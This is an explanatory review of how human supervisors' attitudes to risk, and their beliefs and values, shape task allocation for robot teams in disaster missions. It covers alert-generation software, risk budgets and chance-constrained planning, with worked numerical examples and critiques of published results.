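# How human supervisors' attitudes to risk shape the assignment of tasks to robot teams in dangerous missions

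## Robot teams, their supervisors and attitudes to risk

Multi-robot task allocation is the problem of deciding which robot in a team should do which task. In a warehouse, the decision depends mostly on distance and time. In an earthquake zone or a burning plant, it also depends on danger, because a robot sent to a valuable task may not come back. The person who judges whether the task is worth that risk is often a supervisor, who oversees the team and can assign or reassign its tasks without driving each robot. Two supervisors with the same map, robots and estimates of danger may still choose differently, because people differ in how much expected gain they will give up to avoid a bad outcome. Engineers who write planning software for such teams disagree about how to treat that difference. Few studies address it directly, and most of them rely on simulation.

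### A representative mission

*An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes a mission meant to represent disaster relief in general. An earthquake, flood or wildfire has struck a city and left several square kilometres of broken terrain. First responders mark the most important areas, some at the start and others as news comes in. Supervisors at a base station give each robot instructions and send it out. A robot can contact the supervisors only when it is close to a communication beacon, and the beacons are few and far apart. It therefore works alone for long stretches on conditional orders (explore this area, help any disabled robot you meet there, then go on to the next), and returns later with what it has seen of the terrain and its teammates.

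Any robot may fail along the way because of rough ground or a hardware or software fault. A teammate can try to get it working again, but the attempt may fail or disable the helper too. Re-tasking, or changing the instructions of a robot already sent out, can require sending a second robot to find it and pass on the new ones. The supervisors therefore have to judge danger from old information, and correcting a mistake can expose another robot to it. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta call robot failures in such missions "inevitable" in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, a short workshop version of the work.

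This mission exists only in a simulator, and field trials have been smaller. *Experiments Toward the Application of Multi-Robot Systems to Disaster-Relief Scenarios* (Gregory, Fink and colleagues, 2015) reports nine trials for the US Army Research Laboratory on a site of 175 by 175 metres. The operators had one or two ground robots and twenty minutes to photograph as many marked places as they could and to locate a mock casualty by radio signal. Parts of the site had no radio contact, and in the last trial the operators lost all contact with one of the two robots. A safety operator followed the robots on foot and took control when they got into difficulty, which few real disaster sites would allow.

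The team in *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) is closer in size to the one in the representative mission. One operator supervised five robots in a mock lunar survey, and the team finished 82.3% of its assigned tasks although one robot failed completely. Robot operations in real emergencies can be much more modest. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes a robot sent into a damaged industrial plant, where operators had to drive it by hand through poor visibility and needed ten minutes to cover the short distance to a valve. The representative mission is best read as a projection that combines elements people have tried separately.

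Emergency services may also divide the supervisor's work. *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, by Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, describes drone deployments in which tactical commanders decide which areas the aircraft search, while lower-ranking operators watch individual aircraft and sometimes fly one. The supervisor as defined above is closer to the tactical commander. But an operator who calls an aircraft back in bad weather still changes how much danger the team accepts, and may disrupt the commander's plan.

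### Task allocation as an assignment problem

In its simplest form, the problem has a list of robots, a list of tasks and a reward rᵢⱼ for giving task j to robot i. The mission's designers set the reward according to what the task gains, sometimes minus the energy it uses. The planner pairs robots with tasks to maximise the total reward, giving each robot at most one task and each task at most one robot. This is the linear assignment problem, one of the easier problems in the field. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) notes that the Hungarian method finds the best pairing in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

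Shi and Sukhatme (2024), in *Inverse Risk-sensitive Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, add danger to this picture. Each pairing now has a survival probability pᵢⱼ, the estimated chance that the robot is still intact after the task. Multiplying these probabilities over all the chosen pairings gives the chance that every assigned robot comes through, provided that the robots fail independently of one another. The planner must keep that product at or above a threshold δ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

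Σ (−ln pᵢⱼ) ≤ −ln δ, summed over the chosen pairings.

The threshold now works as a danger budget, and each pairing uses part of it. A task with a survival probability of 0.95 uses 0.05 of the budget, and a task with a survival probability of 0.70 uses 0.36, about seven times as much. The best pairing no longer depends on reward alone, because one high-reward task may use up a budget that could have covered three modest ones. This is the knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited capacity must be filled with the most valuable set of items. Adding it to the assignment problem makes the combined problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments* (2020) also uses the knapsack problem to reach the same result for teams that face an attacker.

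Allocating tasks to robots can be hard even without danger. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) proves that the problem can be NP-hard even when every robot has an unlimited battery and can do every task, because each robot must travel between tasks and the planner must therefore also solve a vehicle-routing problem. Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem*, combine routing with danger. Their robots move through a network in which every leg carries a probability of survival, and each robot must reach its destination with at least a set probability. Their approximate method guarantees at least a certain fraction of the best possible result. That fraction is 1 − e^(−0.95), or about 61%, if each robot must survive with probability 0.95 and the method can plan a single robot's route perfectly.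 Typical results may be much better.

For small teams, the mathematical difficulty matters less than it seems. Shi and Sukhatme checked the quality of their algorithm's solutions with eight robots and eight tasks, which allow about 1.4 million allocations, counting those that leave some robots idle. An ordinary computer can check them all. But it cannot supply the rewards, the survival probabilities or the threshold, and a supervisor's judgement can affect any of them.

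### Two plans for one building

Suppose a supervisor has two robots to search a damaged building with a safe, intact wing and a collapsed one. Under Plan A, both robots search the intact wing, each covering half. Under Plan B, one robot searches the collapsed wing instead, where a search is more valuable but the robot is more likely to be lost.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 10 | 16 |
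| Survival probabilities | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.70 |
| Chance that both robots return | 0.9025 | 0.665 |
| Chance of losing exactly one | 0.095 | 0.32 |
| Chance of losing both | 0.0025 | 0.015 |
| Expected number of robots lost | 0.10 | 0.35 |

If a robot is worth v in the same units as the reward, Plan A is worth 10 − 0.10v on average and Plan B is worth 16 − 0.35v. The two are equal when v is 24. A risk-neutral supervisor, who ranks plans only by their average result, therefore prefers Plan B unless a robot is worth more than 24.

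These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that the reward counts even if the robot is lost afterwards. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) reviews earlier models, some of which credit the team when a robot reaches a place and others only if the robot also survives the mission. The stricter rule is often the realistic one where radio contact is poor, because the pictures stay on the robot until it comes back into range. If each half of the safe wing is worth 5 and the collapsed wing 11, and a lost robot brings back nothing, the expected rewards fall to 9.5 and 12.45, and the robot value at which the plans are equal drops from 24 to 11.8.

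The other assumption is that one robot's failure does not affect the other, but it did in simulations by Al-Hussaini and colleagues. News that one robot was disabled could raise another's chance of missing a planned meeting by as much as 0.41, depending on where and when the breakdown happened, because the second robot might stop to help.

### Risk attitude, belief and value

Risk attitude is how willing a person is to give up expected gain to avoid a chance of a bad outcome, or to accept such a chance for a larger gain. If a robot is worth 20 points, Plan A averages 8 and Plan B averages 9. A supervisor who understands this and still picks Plan A is risk-averse, because she gives up one point of expected gain to cut the chance of losing any robot from 33.5% to 9.75%. If a robot is worth 30 points, Plan A averages 7 and Plan B only 5.5. A supervisor who still picks Plan B is risk-seeking,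 because he accepts a worse average for a chance at the larger reward.

Economists usually express an attitude to risk as a utility function, a curve that gives the satisfaction from each result. For a risk-averse person the curve flattens as results improve, so a loss reduces satisfaction more than an equal gain increases it. With the curve u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/20) and a robot again worth 20, the supervisor would value Plan A the same as a guaranteed 6.7 points and Plan B the same as a guaranteed 6.0, and would choose Plan A despite its lower average. An even more cautious supervisor, who looked only at the worst possible case, would choose Plan B, because either plan can lose both robots and Plan B would have earned six more points.

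Supervisors' estimates of danger, and the values they place on robots and rescues, can lead to the same choices as their attitudes to risk. A supervisor who thinks the collapsed wing gives a robot only a 50% chance of surviving will expect Plan B to lose an average of 0.55 robots. If a robot is worth 20, Plan B then averages 5 against Plan A's 8, so a risk-neutral supervisor will choose Plan A. A risk-neutral supervisor who accepts the original probabilities but has no spare robots, and therefore values each one at 30, will also choose Plan A. By contrast, a supervisor who places a higher value on reaching a trapped person will choose Plan B more readily, even without a taste for risk.

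Disagreements about beliefs, values and attitudes to risk need different remedies. Better sensor data or a record of past failures can correct a mistaken belief. The value of a robot or of a rescued person is for the organisation responsible for both to decide. People may agree on all of this and still differ in their attitudes to risk, and only then does anyone have to decide whether the plan should reflect the supervisor's attitude.

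It is difficult to tell from supervisors' behaviour whether they differ in their attitudes to risk, their values or their beliefs. In the Army trials, the operator of one robot regularly gave it several places to photograph before it returned to radio range. The operator of the other gave it only one or two, which Gregory and colleagues call "a safer approach" because fewer pictures would be lost with the robot, though it took more of the operator's attention. The operators may have had different attitudes to risk, but they may also have differed in how much they valued the pictures or minded the extra work. A difference in beliefs seems the weakest explanation, because the cautiously handled robot had the more reliable radio link.

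Shi and Sukhatme include the cost of repairing a robot in the reward, calculate the chance of damage with a formula based on the relative sizes of robot and target, and use a separate function to describe how the supervisor weights that chance. In their motivating example, however, the robots come through several rounds unharmed, so the supervisor concludes that the formula overstates the danger and proposes a bolder allocation. The supervisor's belief about the danger has changed, but the algorithm would record this as a change in how the supervisor weights risk.

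### Four views and three questions

Al-Hussaini and colleagues hold that the supervisor should assign the tasks, so that her risk preferences govern the assignments, while software warns her of likely problems. Constraints like the one Jorgensen and colleagues use suit a different division of labour, in which the supervisor sets a limit on risk before planning and the algorithm finds the best allocation within it. Shi and Sukhatme would have the software infer the supervisor's attitude to risk from the allocations she proposes, then plan accordingly. Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar (2021), in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, leave out the supervisor's attitude and let the requirements of the task determine how much risk the team takes.

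These views differ on three questions. The first is whose attitude to risk should count, and whether it stays stable long enough to record or learn. Shi and Sukhatme themselves expect people to become bolder or more careful as results come in. The second is how many robots one person can supervise, since a supervisor without time to weigh each assignment will in practice leave most of them to the software. The third is whether a supervisor's input makes missions safer, measured by how many robots return and how many people are reached.

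## The view that the supervisor should decide and the software should warn

Al-Hussaini and colleagues, of the University of Southern California (USC) and the US Army Research Laboratory, want the supervisor's risk preferences to govern the assignments because choices in a disaster mission can lead to deaths. They add that people bring varied expertise and can adapt when a plan stops working.

Supervisors also tire, work under emotional strain and are slow to see how one event will affect several robots. Al-Hussaini and colleagues fear that they will issue "erroneous, slow-paced, or ill-advised commands". They propose a warning system, which they compare to a car's lane-departure alarm, where the driver still steers. Earlier alert systems for disaster robots notified the supervisor after something had gone wrong. This one checks her orders for likely problems so that she can change them in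 time.

The argument depends on the difference between a supervisor's attitude to risk and her beliefs about danger, although the 2019 paper does not state this difference explicitly. From a good warning, she would learn of a report she had missed, and she would still decide for herself whether the task was worth the danger.

### From orders to simulations

The framework breaks the supervisor's English instructions down into seven kinds of task: explore, navigate, rescue, rendezvous, relay, return and wait. In a rendezvous, robots meet at a set place and time to exchange information. In a relay, one robot finds another and replaces its instructions. The supervisor's instructions first become pseudocode, a semi-formal text in which every "if" and "while" is explicit. The pseudocode then becomes a task transition model, a diagram of a robot's tasks in which each arrow is labelled with the condition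 for moving from one task to the next. Al-Hussaini and colleagues left natural language processing of the commands to future work.

The software simulates each robot as a state machine, a model that is in one state at a time and changes state when a condition holds. A rendezvous, for instance, has three states: travelling to the meeting place, waiting there and meeting. The model also stores the robot's past states, its record of events and its latest information about teammates, because many orders depend on what has already happened.

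Whenever a robot returns with news, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times, with all the state machines interacting. The supervisor's information is older for some robots than for others. If the latest report on one robot dates from 10:00 and on another from 10:20, the simulation starts at 10:00 and fills in what the first robot may have done since. It therefore estimates what may already have gone wrong as well as what may go wrong later.

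Each run draws breakdowns and rescue outcomes at random from estimated models. The estimated probability of an unwanted situation is the share of runs in which it occurs. Al-Hussaini and colleagues concede that adequate models of these chances are difficult to build, and that the estimates may represent a real mission poorly as the system grows larger and more uncertain.

### What sets off a warning

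The supervisor picks the situations she wants to know about from a list, or composes her own, and sets a probability threshold for each. A computer can check a simulated mission only against an exact description, so the framework expresses each situation in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about the timing and order of events. Its operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Al-Hussaini and colleagues use it to describe robots that switch back and forth between two tasks, meetings and rescues that are unlikely to happen, repeated rescues of the same robot, journeys through risky regions, too many robots exploring one place, and long trips to or from a meeting.

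For a missed rendezvous between robots i and j, due at place X between times t₁ and t₂, the condition should be:

P[ always between t₁ and t₂: not (i at X and j at X) ] ≥ p

The software warns the supervisor if the probability that the two robots are never at the meeting place together during the agreed period is at least p. Both published versions of the formula for this warning have "eventually" where "always" belongs, which changes the condition to "at some moment in the period, the robots are not together". Two robots due to meet between 2:00 and 2:30 that met at 2:10 would then count as having missed each other, because they were apart at 2:05. The simulations probably did not include this error, since a program that did would have reported almost every meeting as a failure.

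A threshold can mean different things in different conditions. The alert for risky regions classes each region as risky or not, then estimates the chance that a robot will pass through a risky one. If a region where 3% of robots break down is classed as risky, a robot certain to cross it would set off this alert at any threshold. But an alert based on the chance of a breakdown would not go off at a threshold of 5%. Whoever decides which regions count as risky is therefore also deciding how much danger deserves a warning.

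None of the published examples covers a supervisor who is too careful. If she keeps every robot out of a collapsed wing where someone may be trapped, nothing on the list will alert her to what the team is missing. The notation could easily express a suitable condition, such as "no robot is likely to search the east wing within an hour", but she would have to think of it herself. A supervisor who relies on the standard list gets reminders of danger and wasted effort, and may become more cautious than she would choose to be.

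### Proving that something cannot happen

Simulation alone cannot show that an event is impossible, because an event that never occurs in 10,000 runs may just be rare. When the estimated probability is zero, the software can run a separate reachability check, which ignores everything uncertain and uses only the robots' instructions, last known positions and top speeds. The check removes the conditions from a robot's task transition model, leaving a network of tasks joined by arrows, and follows every route from the robot's last known task. If no route leads to the task in question, the robot cannot reach it under its present orders. The robot also cannot arrive in time if travelling in a straight line at top speed would take longer than the time left.

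Both tests are optimistic about what the robot can reach. A condition may block a route that the search treats as open, and no real path is shorter than a straight line. The check can therefore miss an impossible event, but it should not rule out an event that could happen.

Teammates complicate the proof because they can relay new orders to a robot or rescue a disabled one and bring it back into action. The software has to rule out those possibilities too. It must also allow for orders that do not name a specific robot, such as an order to rescue any robot within 20 metres.

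In one example from Al-Hussaini and colleagues, a robot is ordered to explore areas 1 and 2 and rescue any disabled robot it finds there. If a certain event occurs, it must move on to areas 3 and 4. Its most recent report is from area 3 when the supervisor learns that a teammate has broken down in area 2. The robot's orders don't send it back to area 2 for a rescue, and no robot in the field has orders that could change its instructions. If the reports are correct and the robots follow their orders, the supervisor can be certain that this robot will not help, and she can send another.

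### Random and targeted simulation

Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested several alert conditions in a simulator they wrote. In one test, a robot's breakdown lowered a second robot's chance of making its rendezvous by 0 to 41%. The workshop version of the paper instead gives 0 to 0.41 as the second robot's chance of missing the meeting, which is equivalent only if that robot was otherwise certain to arrive. The breakdown had no effect if the second robot never came near the first, or found it long before the meeting or after it. The chance fell when the second robot began a rescue too close to the meeting time, because its orders gave rescue priority over the meeting. The researchers argue that people could not easily work this out under pressure, which is plausible, but no people took part in the test.

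In another scenario, a commander ordered a robot to rescue disabled teammates but mistakenly left out the condition that nobody had helped them yet. If a rescue failed, the robot would go back to exploring, find the same disabled teammate beside it and try again. This could continue until the teammate recovered or the rescuer broke down too.

The fault needs an unlikely combination of a nearby breakdown and a failed rescue, so ordinary random simulation seldom produces it. Al-Hussaini and colleagues found a probability of 0.00015 in 20,000 random runs. They then tried what they call smart simulation, which triggers the critical events on purpose. The software measures how often the fault follows those events and multiplies the result by the probability of the events themselves:

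P(fault) = P(critical events) × P(fault, given those events)

Suppose, for illustration, that the critical events occur in one mission in 1,000 and that the fault follows in 13% of those missions. The probability of the fault in a given mission is then 0.00013, which is also the published estimate from 500 targeted runs. With these invented figures, about 65 of 500 targeted runs would show the fault, while 500 random runs would have a 94% chance of never showing it.

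The closeness of the two published estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. A probability of 0.00015 in 20,000 runs is three events, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true probability anywhere from about 0.00003 to 0.00044. Both methods take their breakdown rates from the same model of the mission, so an error in the model could make both estimates wrong even if they agreed perfectly. Targeted simulation also leaves out any cause of the fault that its designers did not think to trigger.

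The claimed saving is also too large. Al-Hussaini and colleagues say that random simulation needs at least 14,000 runs to detect the fault with confidence, and that their method cuts this number by a factor of at least 100. But 14,000 divided by 500 is 28, and even the full 20,000 runs would give only 40. A 28-fold saving is still useful to a supervisor who is waiting for an answer, and the principle behind the method is sound.

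Targeted runs are especially important for this alert because its threshold is zero, meaning the software should warn if there is any chance that the robot will oscillate between tasks. With random simulation, whether the software warns depends on luck and the number of runs. If the true probability of oscillation is 0.00015, there is an 86% chance that 1,000 random runs will all miss it and the supervisor will get no warning.

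### How a threshold expresses an attitude to risk

Suppose re-tasking a robot takes 10 minutes and prevents a failure that would delay the mission by 200 minutes. If the failure has probability p, doing nothing delays the mission by 200p minutes on average. Re-tasking is better when 200p is more than 10, so the software should warn the supervisor when p passes 10/200, or 0.05. More generally, the alert threshold for a risk-neutral supervisor is the loss from re-tasking divided by the loss it would prevent.

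A risk-averse supervisor would want to know sooner. For someone who feels the harm of losing x minutes as e^(x/100) − 1, losing 200 minutes is about 61 times as bad as losing 10, rather than 20 times. Her threshold is 1/61, or 0.016. A risk-seeking supervisor whose sense of harm follows 1 − e^(−x/100) would regard the large loss as only nine times as bad, and would wait until the probability reached 0.11. The same threshold can also have causes that have nothing to do with attitude to risk:

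| Supervisor | Alert threshold |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.05 |
| Risk-averse | 0.016 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.11 |
| Risk-neutral, but values the loss at 400 minutes | 0.025 |
| Risk-neutral, but expects re-tasking to work only half the time | 0.10 |
| Risk-neutral, but must send a messenger robot with a 2% chance of an equal loss | 0.07 |

A supervisor who sets her warning threshold at 0.10 may like taking risks, or she may doubt that a messenger will find the robot in time. Her threshold may also need to change during the mission. Once she has lost her only spare robot, the next failure will harm the mission more, so a threshold that suited her earlier will be too high.

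The cost ratio is a reason to doubt that the software should warn about every possibility, however remote. With a probability of 0.00015 and a loss of 200 minutes, the oscillation fault loses an average of 0.03 minutes, or about two seconds. A risk-neutral supervisor should spend no longer than that preventing it. A threshold of zero makes more sense if the fault could destroy the robot, or if she can correct the order with almost no effort. Al-Hussaini and colleagues have the second case partly in mind, since they want the software to find the fault before the robot leaves.

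They left open how to choose thresholds that match a supervisor's preferences, and suggested future choice experiments to settle it. People would compare possible mission outcomes, and researchers would infer their trade-offs from the answers. Researchers might ask, for example, whether someone would rather lose 30 minutes for certain or accept a one-in-ten chance of losing a robot. Shi and Sukhatme later pursued a related idea, but inferred the supervisor's attitude from the allocations she proposed.

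### The price of a low threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, which soon outnumber the true ones when failures are uncommon. Suppose 5% of orders would fail, and the software warns the supervisor about 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 orders, it would flag 45 of the 50 that would fail and 95 of the 950 that would succeed. Only 45 of the 140 alerts, or about a third, would be true.

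These alerts may still be worth having. Using the figures given above, acting on all 140 would take 1,400 minutes and save 9,000. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate to 98% and the false alarm rate to 30%. The software would catch four more failures and produce 190 more false alarms. Acting on these 194 extra alerts would take 1,940 minutes and save only 800. A risk-neutral supervisor should reject the lower threshold, although a sufficiently risk-averse one might accept it.

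The calculation assumes that she examines every alert as carefully as the first. With five robots and six checks on each, a single round of news would produce about four alerts at the original rates, three of them false. If she began to dismiss half of all alerts without looking, the benefit would also halve. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, found that operators with freely displayed alarms noticed failures faster but did not find more victims.

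Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built monitoring software for an Army operation with hundreds of people, robots and vehicles, and for a team of a few robots. They tried to avoid overloading the operator by considering the value of each alert, and experts in the field judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. That result does not contradict the arithmetic above, because an expert may want a warning even if the danger never materialises, and may not want an accurate warning about something trivial. The software also responded to reported events that threatened the plan or the team, and a forecast of future events is likely to be wrong more often.

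### From rescue policies to suggested assignments

The USC and Army group had already worked on one of the riskiest decisions in these missions, whether a robot should try to revive a disabled teammate. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta approached it through policies, which are rules that assign an action to each situation a robot may meet, in two 2018 papers, *Generation of Context-Dependent Policies for Robot Rescue Decision-Making in Multi-Robot Teams* and *A Policy Synthesis-Based Framework for Robot Rescue Decision-Making in Multi-Robot Exploration*.

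Such a rule cannot be neutral about risk. Suppose a team has one working robot and one disabled robot, and a rescue attempt has a 50% chance of success, a 30% chance of harmless failure and a 20% chance of disabling the rescuer. An attempt leaves an average of 1.3 working robots, compared with one if the rescuer stays away, but it also has a 20% chance of leaving none. A cautious supervisor might refuse the rescue with a team of two and approve it with a team of ten, where losing one more robot would matter less. But she cannot make that decision for a robot out of radio range, so somebody has to build an attitude to risk into its orders before it leaves, even in a system that reserves the important decisions for her.

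Gregory, Al-Hussaini and Gupta (2019), in *Heuristics-Based Multi-Agent Task Allocation for Resilient Operations*, used heuristics to allocate tasks. These are rules of thumb that find a workable answer quickly but do not guarantee the best one. They questioned the common simplification that what happens next depends only on a robot's present state and not on how it got there. In the case of the faulty rescue order, a robot about to make its fifth attempt to rescue the same teammate may look exactly like one about to make its first, and the fault is visible only in its history.

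The group then moved from warning about orders towards proposing them. *Generating Alerts to Assist With Task Assignments in Human-Supervised Multi-Robot Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2020) applied alerts to task assignment. *Generating Task Reallocation Suggestions to Handle Contingencies in Human-Supervised Multi-Robot Missions* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and Gupta, 2024), which USC had announced in January 2023, added suggestions for reassigning tasks after a setback. The version of the framework in *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024) combines heuristic task selection with forward simulations that estimate the chances of trouble to produce its suggestions.

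Having the software suggest alternatives, instead of only issuing alerts, saves the supervisor work but gives it more influence over how much danger the team accepts. She still makes the final decision, but the options already reflect someone else's view of acceptable risk. If its heuristics leave out a dangerous but valuable assignment, such as searching the collapsed wing of a building, a bold supervisor may never consider it.

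Preliminary user studies influenced the design of the version that Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested on people in 2024. The supervisors in that test made better and faster decisions when they used it. The study's abstract does not mention thresholds fitted to individual supervisors, and it is unclear whether the group ever ran the choice experiments it proposed in 2019.

The 2019 paper also did not test its opening premise, that a human supervisor's risk preferences affect how tasks are allocated. To test it, researchers would have to measure supervisors' attitudes to risk separately, perhaps through choices between simple gambles, and then give cautious and bold supervisors the same mission and the same alerts. If the premise is right, the two groups should agree about what is likely to go wrong and still assign the robots differently. If both groups abandon any order that sets off an alert,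 whoever chose the alert thresholds is deciding how much danger the team accepts.

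## The view that the supervisor should set a risk limit in advance

With warning software, the supervisor judges each risky assignment as it comes up. Alternatively, she can decide once, before planning starts, by setting a risk limit that every allocation must meet. She might require at least a 70% chance that all the robots return. The planner would then look for the most rewarding allocation that meets this requirement.

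NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has proposed a project, *Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning*, in which operators give the robots high-level goals and limits on risk instead of a detailed sequence of commands. The robots choose their own actions within those limits and respond to setbacks without waiting for instructions. They keep the operators informed of the risks, and the operators can change the goals or limits during the mission. JPL expects this to lighten the operators' mental workload and make missions safer, but its description of the project reports no trials.

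Limits set in advance are most useful where communication is poor. If a robot finds its road blocked while out of radio range, the supervisor cannot tell it whether a detour past a collapsed building is worth the danger, but the robot can check the detour against its stored limit. A numerical limit is also easy for other people to examine. The organisation that owns the robots can review it before the mission and, if a robot is lost, check whether the plan stayed within it.

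*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) describes three ways to balance risk against performance. A planner can maximise the average result after subtracting a penalty for failure, maximise performance while keeping risk below a limit, or minimise risk while keeping performance above a minimum. Ono and Williams leave the choice to the operator, but consider a risk limit particularly useful when failure is unlikely and very harmful, such as when someone could die.

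The three methods can lead to different choices for the damaged building described earlier, where Plan A keeps both robots in the intact wing and Plan B sends one into the collapsed wing. If the penalty for losing a robot is 20 points, the penalty method selects Plan B, which scores 9 points to Plan A's 8. Requiring at least a 0.70 chance that both robots return rules out Plan B, while requiring a reward of at least 12 points rules out Plan A.

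### A joint limit on survival

A joint limit δ, the lowest acceptable probability that all the robots return, gives the planner the danger budget described earlier. If robots fail independently, the total budget is −ln δ, and a robot with survival probability p uses −ln p of it. With δ at 0.70, the budget is 0.357. Plan A uses 0.103, or 0.051 for each robot. Plan B would use 0.408, which is over budget because the robot in the collapsed wing uses the whole 0.357 by itself. The planner therefore rejects Plan B, and would do so even if the collapsed wing were worth a thousand points.

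But the planner may not choose Plan A either. Suppose the collapsed wing alone is worth 11 points and the planner can send one robot there while leaving the other at the base. This third plan gives a 0.70 chance that both robots are intact at the end, which just meets the limit, and earns one point more than Plan A. If a robot is worth 20 points, the plan averages only 5 points after losses, the worst of the three. The planner still chooses it because risk within the limit doesn't lower a plan's score. A supervisor can avoid this by combining the limit with a penalty for each expected loss, which would make the planner choose Plan A.

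The limit also becomes stricter for each robot as the team grows. Ten robots that each have a 0.95 chance of surviving all return with a probability of only 0.60. To meet a joint limit of 0.70, each would need a survival probability of about 0.965. For a team of any size, this limit allows an average loss of no more than 0.36 robots, which is 18% of a team of two but less than 4% of a team of ten. That makes sense if losing any member means failure, as Ono and Williams say of missions with human crews. It makes less sense for a large team of cheap robots that an agency bought because losing some would be acceptable.

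### Limits for individual robots

Jorgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each robot its own survival limit, so adding a robot does not tighten the limit on the others. They consider an aid agency that sends vehicles between sites in a war zone and wants to reach as many sites as possible without losing too many vehicles. Their small example has five sites, including the base, and each robot must return with a probability of at least 0.75. One robot can visit four sites on a route it survives with probability 0.794, and it reaches 3.88 of them on average. A second robot on an overlapping route raises the team's average to 4.905 sites.

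Their method can also quickly show which sites a limit rules out. For each site, the software finds the safest route there and a safe route back, then checks whether the two together exceed the robot's danger budget. If a robot has a 0.85 chance of surviving each leg, its chance of returning is about 0.72, so a limit of 0.75 rules out the site. A supervisor who has trouble choosing between 0.70 and 0.75 may find it easier to compare maps of the places no robot would visit under each limit.

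Individual limits don't control the team's total losses. If ten robots each have a survival probability of 0.75, the chance that they all return is under 6%, and there is a 22% chance of losing four or more. A supervisor could instead limit the number of losses, for example by requiring at least a 90% chance of losing no more than one robot. Ten robots with survival probabilities of 0.95 would meet that requirement but fail a joint limit of 0.70. However, the probability is no longer a simple product, so the planner can't use the logarithmic budget.

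### Dividing a team's allowance

All these limits are chance constraints, which require a stated condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Planning for a whole team under one chance constraint is difficult, so engineers often divide the allowed risk among the robots and let each plan within its share. Ono and Williams give the example of two unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire. One drops water and the other watches the fire, and the mission fails if either is lost. The operator allows a 0.1% chance of failure. Both aircraft work better at low altitude, where the danger is greater, but the water tanker gains more from flying low, so it should receive most of the allowed risk.

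The division relies on Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. One aircraft could be allowed a 0.08% risk and the other 0.02%, and each could divide its share among the parts of its route. Unlike the product of survival probabilities, this sum is safe to use even if the failures are connected, but it can overstate the risk. It gives a 35% chance of losing a robot under Plan B, when the true figure for independent failures is 33.5%, so a limit of 34% would rule out the plan unnecessarily. The difference is negligible for risks as small as those of the aircraft.

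Dividing the allowance equally is simplest, but *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes this as generally conservative. Suppose the tanker would save 20 minutes if it had the whole allowance, the other aircraft would save 10, and each saving grows with the square root of the share. An equal split saves 21.2 minutes in total, while giving the tanker 0.08% and the other aircraft 0.02% saves 22.4.

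Ono and Williams find the best split through a simulated market. The software sets a price for risk, and the planner for each aircraft calculates how large a share to buy at that price. In the example above, at a price of 0.9 minutes for each 0.01% of risk, the two planners request 0.154% in total, which is more than the operator allowed, so the software raises the price. At about 1.12 minutes, the requests add up to 0.1%. The planners need to exchange only prices and requested shares. The method assumes that each additional bit of risk brings a smaller gain than the one before, and that the planners know the distribution of disturbances such as wind. Ono and Williams tested the method in simulation.

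With a 0.1% limit, the supervisor gives up 1.12 minutes to avoid a 0.01% chance of failure, which amounts to treating a failed mission as a loss of about 11,200 minutes, or nearly eight days. If she could repeat the mission tomorrow and would lose little else, her limit is too strict. On a mission where accepting more risk would save less time, the same limit would imply that failure is a smaller loss. So a supervisor who always sets the same limit may not be applying the same attitude to risk.

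Other methods start with a trial division of the risk limit and then adjust the shares. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes an earlier algorithm by Ono and Williams that moves risk from the parts of a plan that don't need their full share to the parts that do. That algorithm must start from a plan that already respects every share. The 2018 method gives the spare risk to parts that exceed their share, which helps the planner find an acceptable plan to begin with. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) does much the same for a team. If a robot cannot find a route within its share, the software gives it the minimum extra risk it needs and takes that amount from teammates with risk to spare.

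### Limits on what the mission achieves

A chance constraint can also apply to the mission's score. Ponda, Johnson and How (2012), in *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, have the planner maximise the score that the team will exceed with a stated probability, such as 95%. They simulated six drones and 60 tasks, with uncertain travel speeds and task durations. Their planner could guarantee a higher score than one that ignored the uncertainty, because it avoided adding tasks that might delay more valuable ones. It also did better than a planner that prepared for the worst case, except when the allowed risk was zero, which made the two equivalent.

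Each robot can take more risk when the limit applies to the team's total score than when it applies to losing robots, because one drone's high score can make up for another's low one. Under the formula of Ponda and colleagues, six identical drones with independent, normally distributed scores can each accept a 25% risk of missing their own target while the team has only a 5% risk of missing the total. If each drone also planned for a 5% risk, the team's risk would fall to about 0.003%, but the team would give up part of its score for more certainty than the supervisor required. If the supervisor instead set a 5% limit on the risk of losing any of the six robots, each could accept a risk of only about 0.8%, because a robot that returns does not make up for one that is lost.

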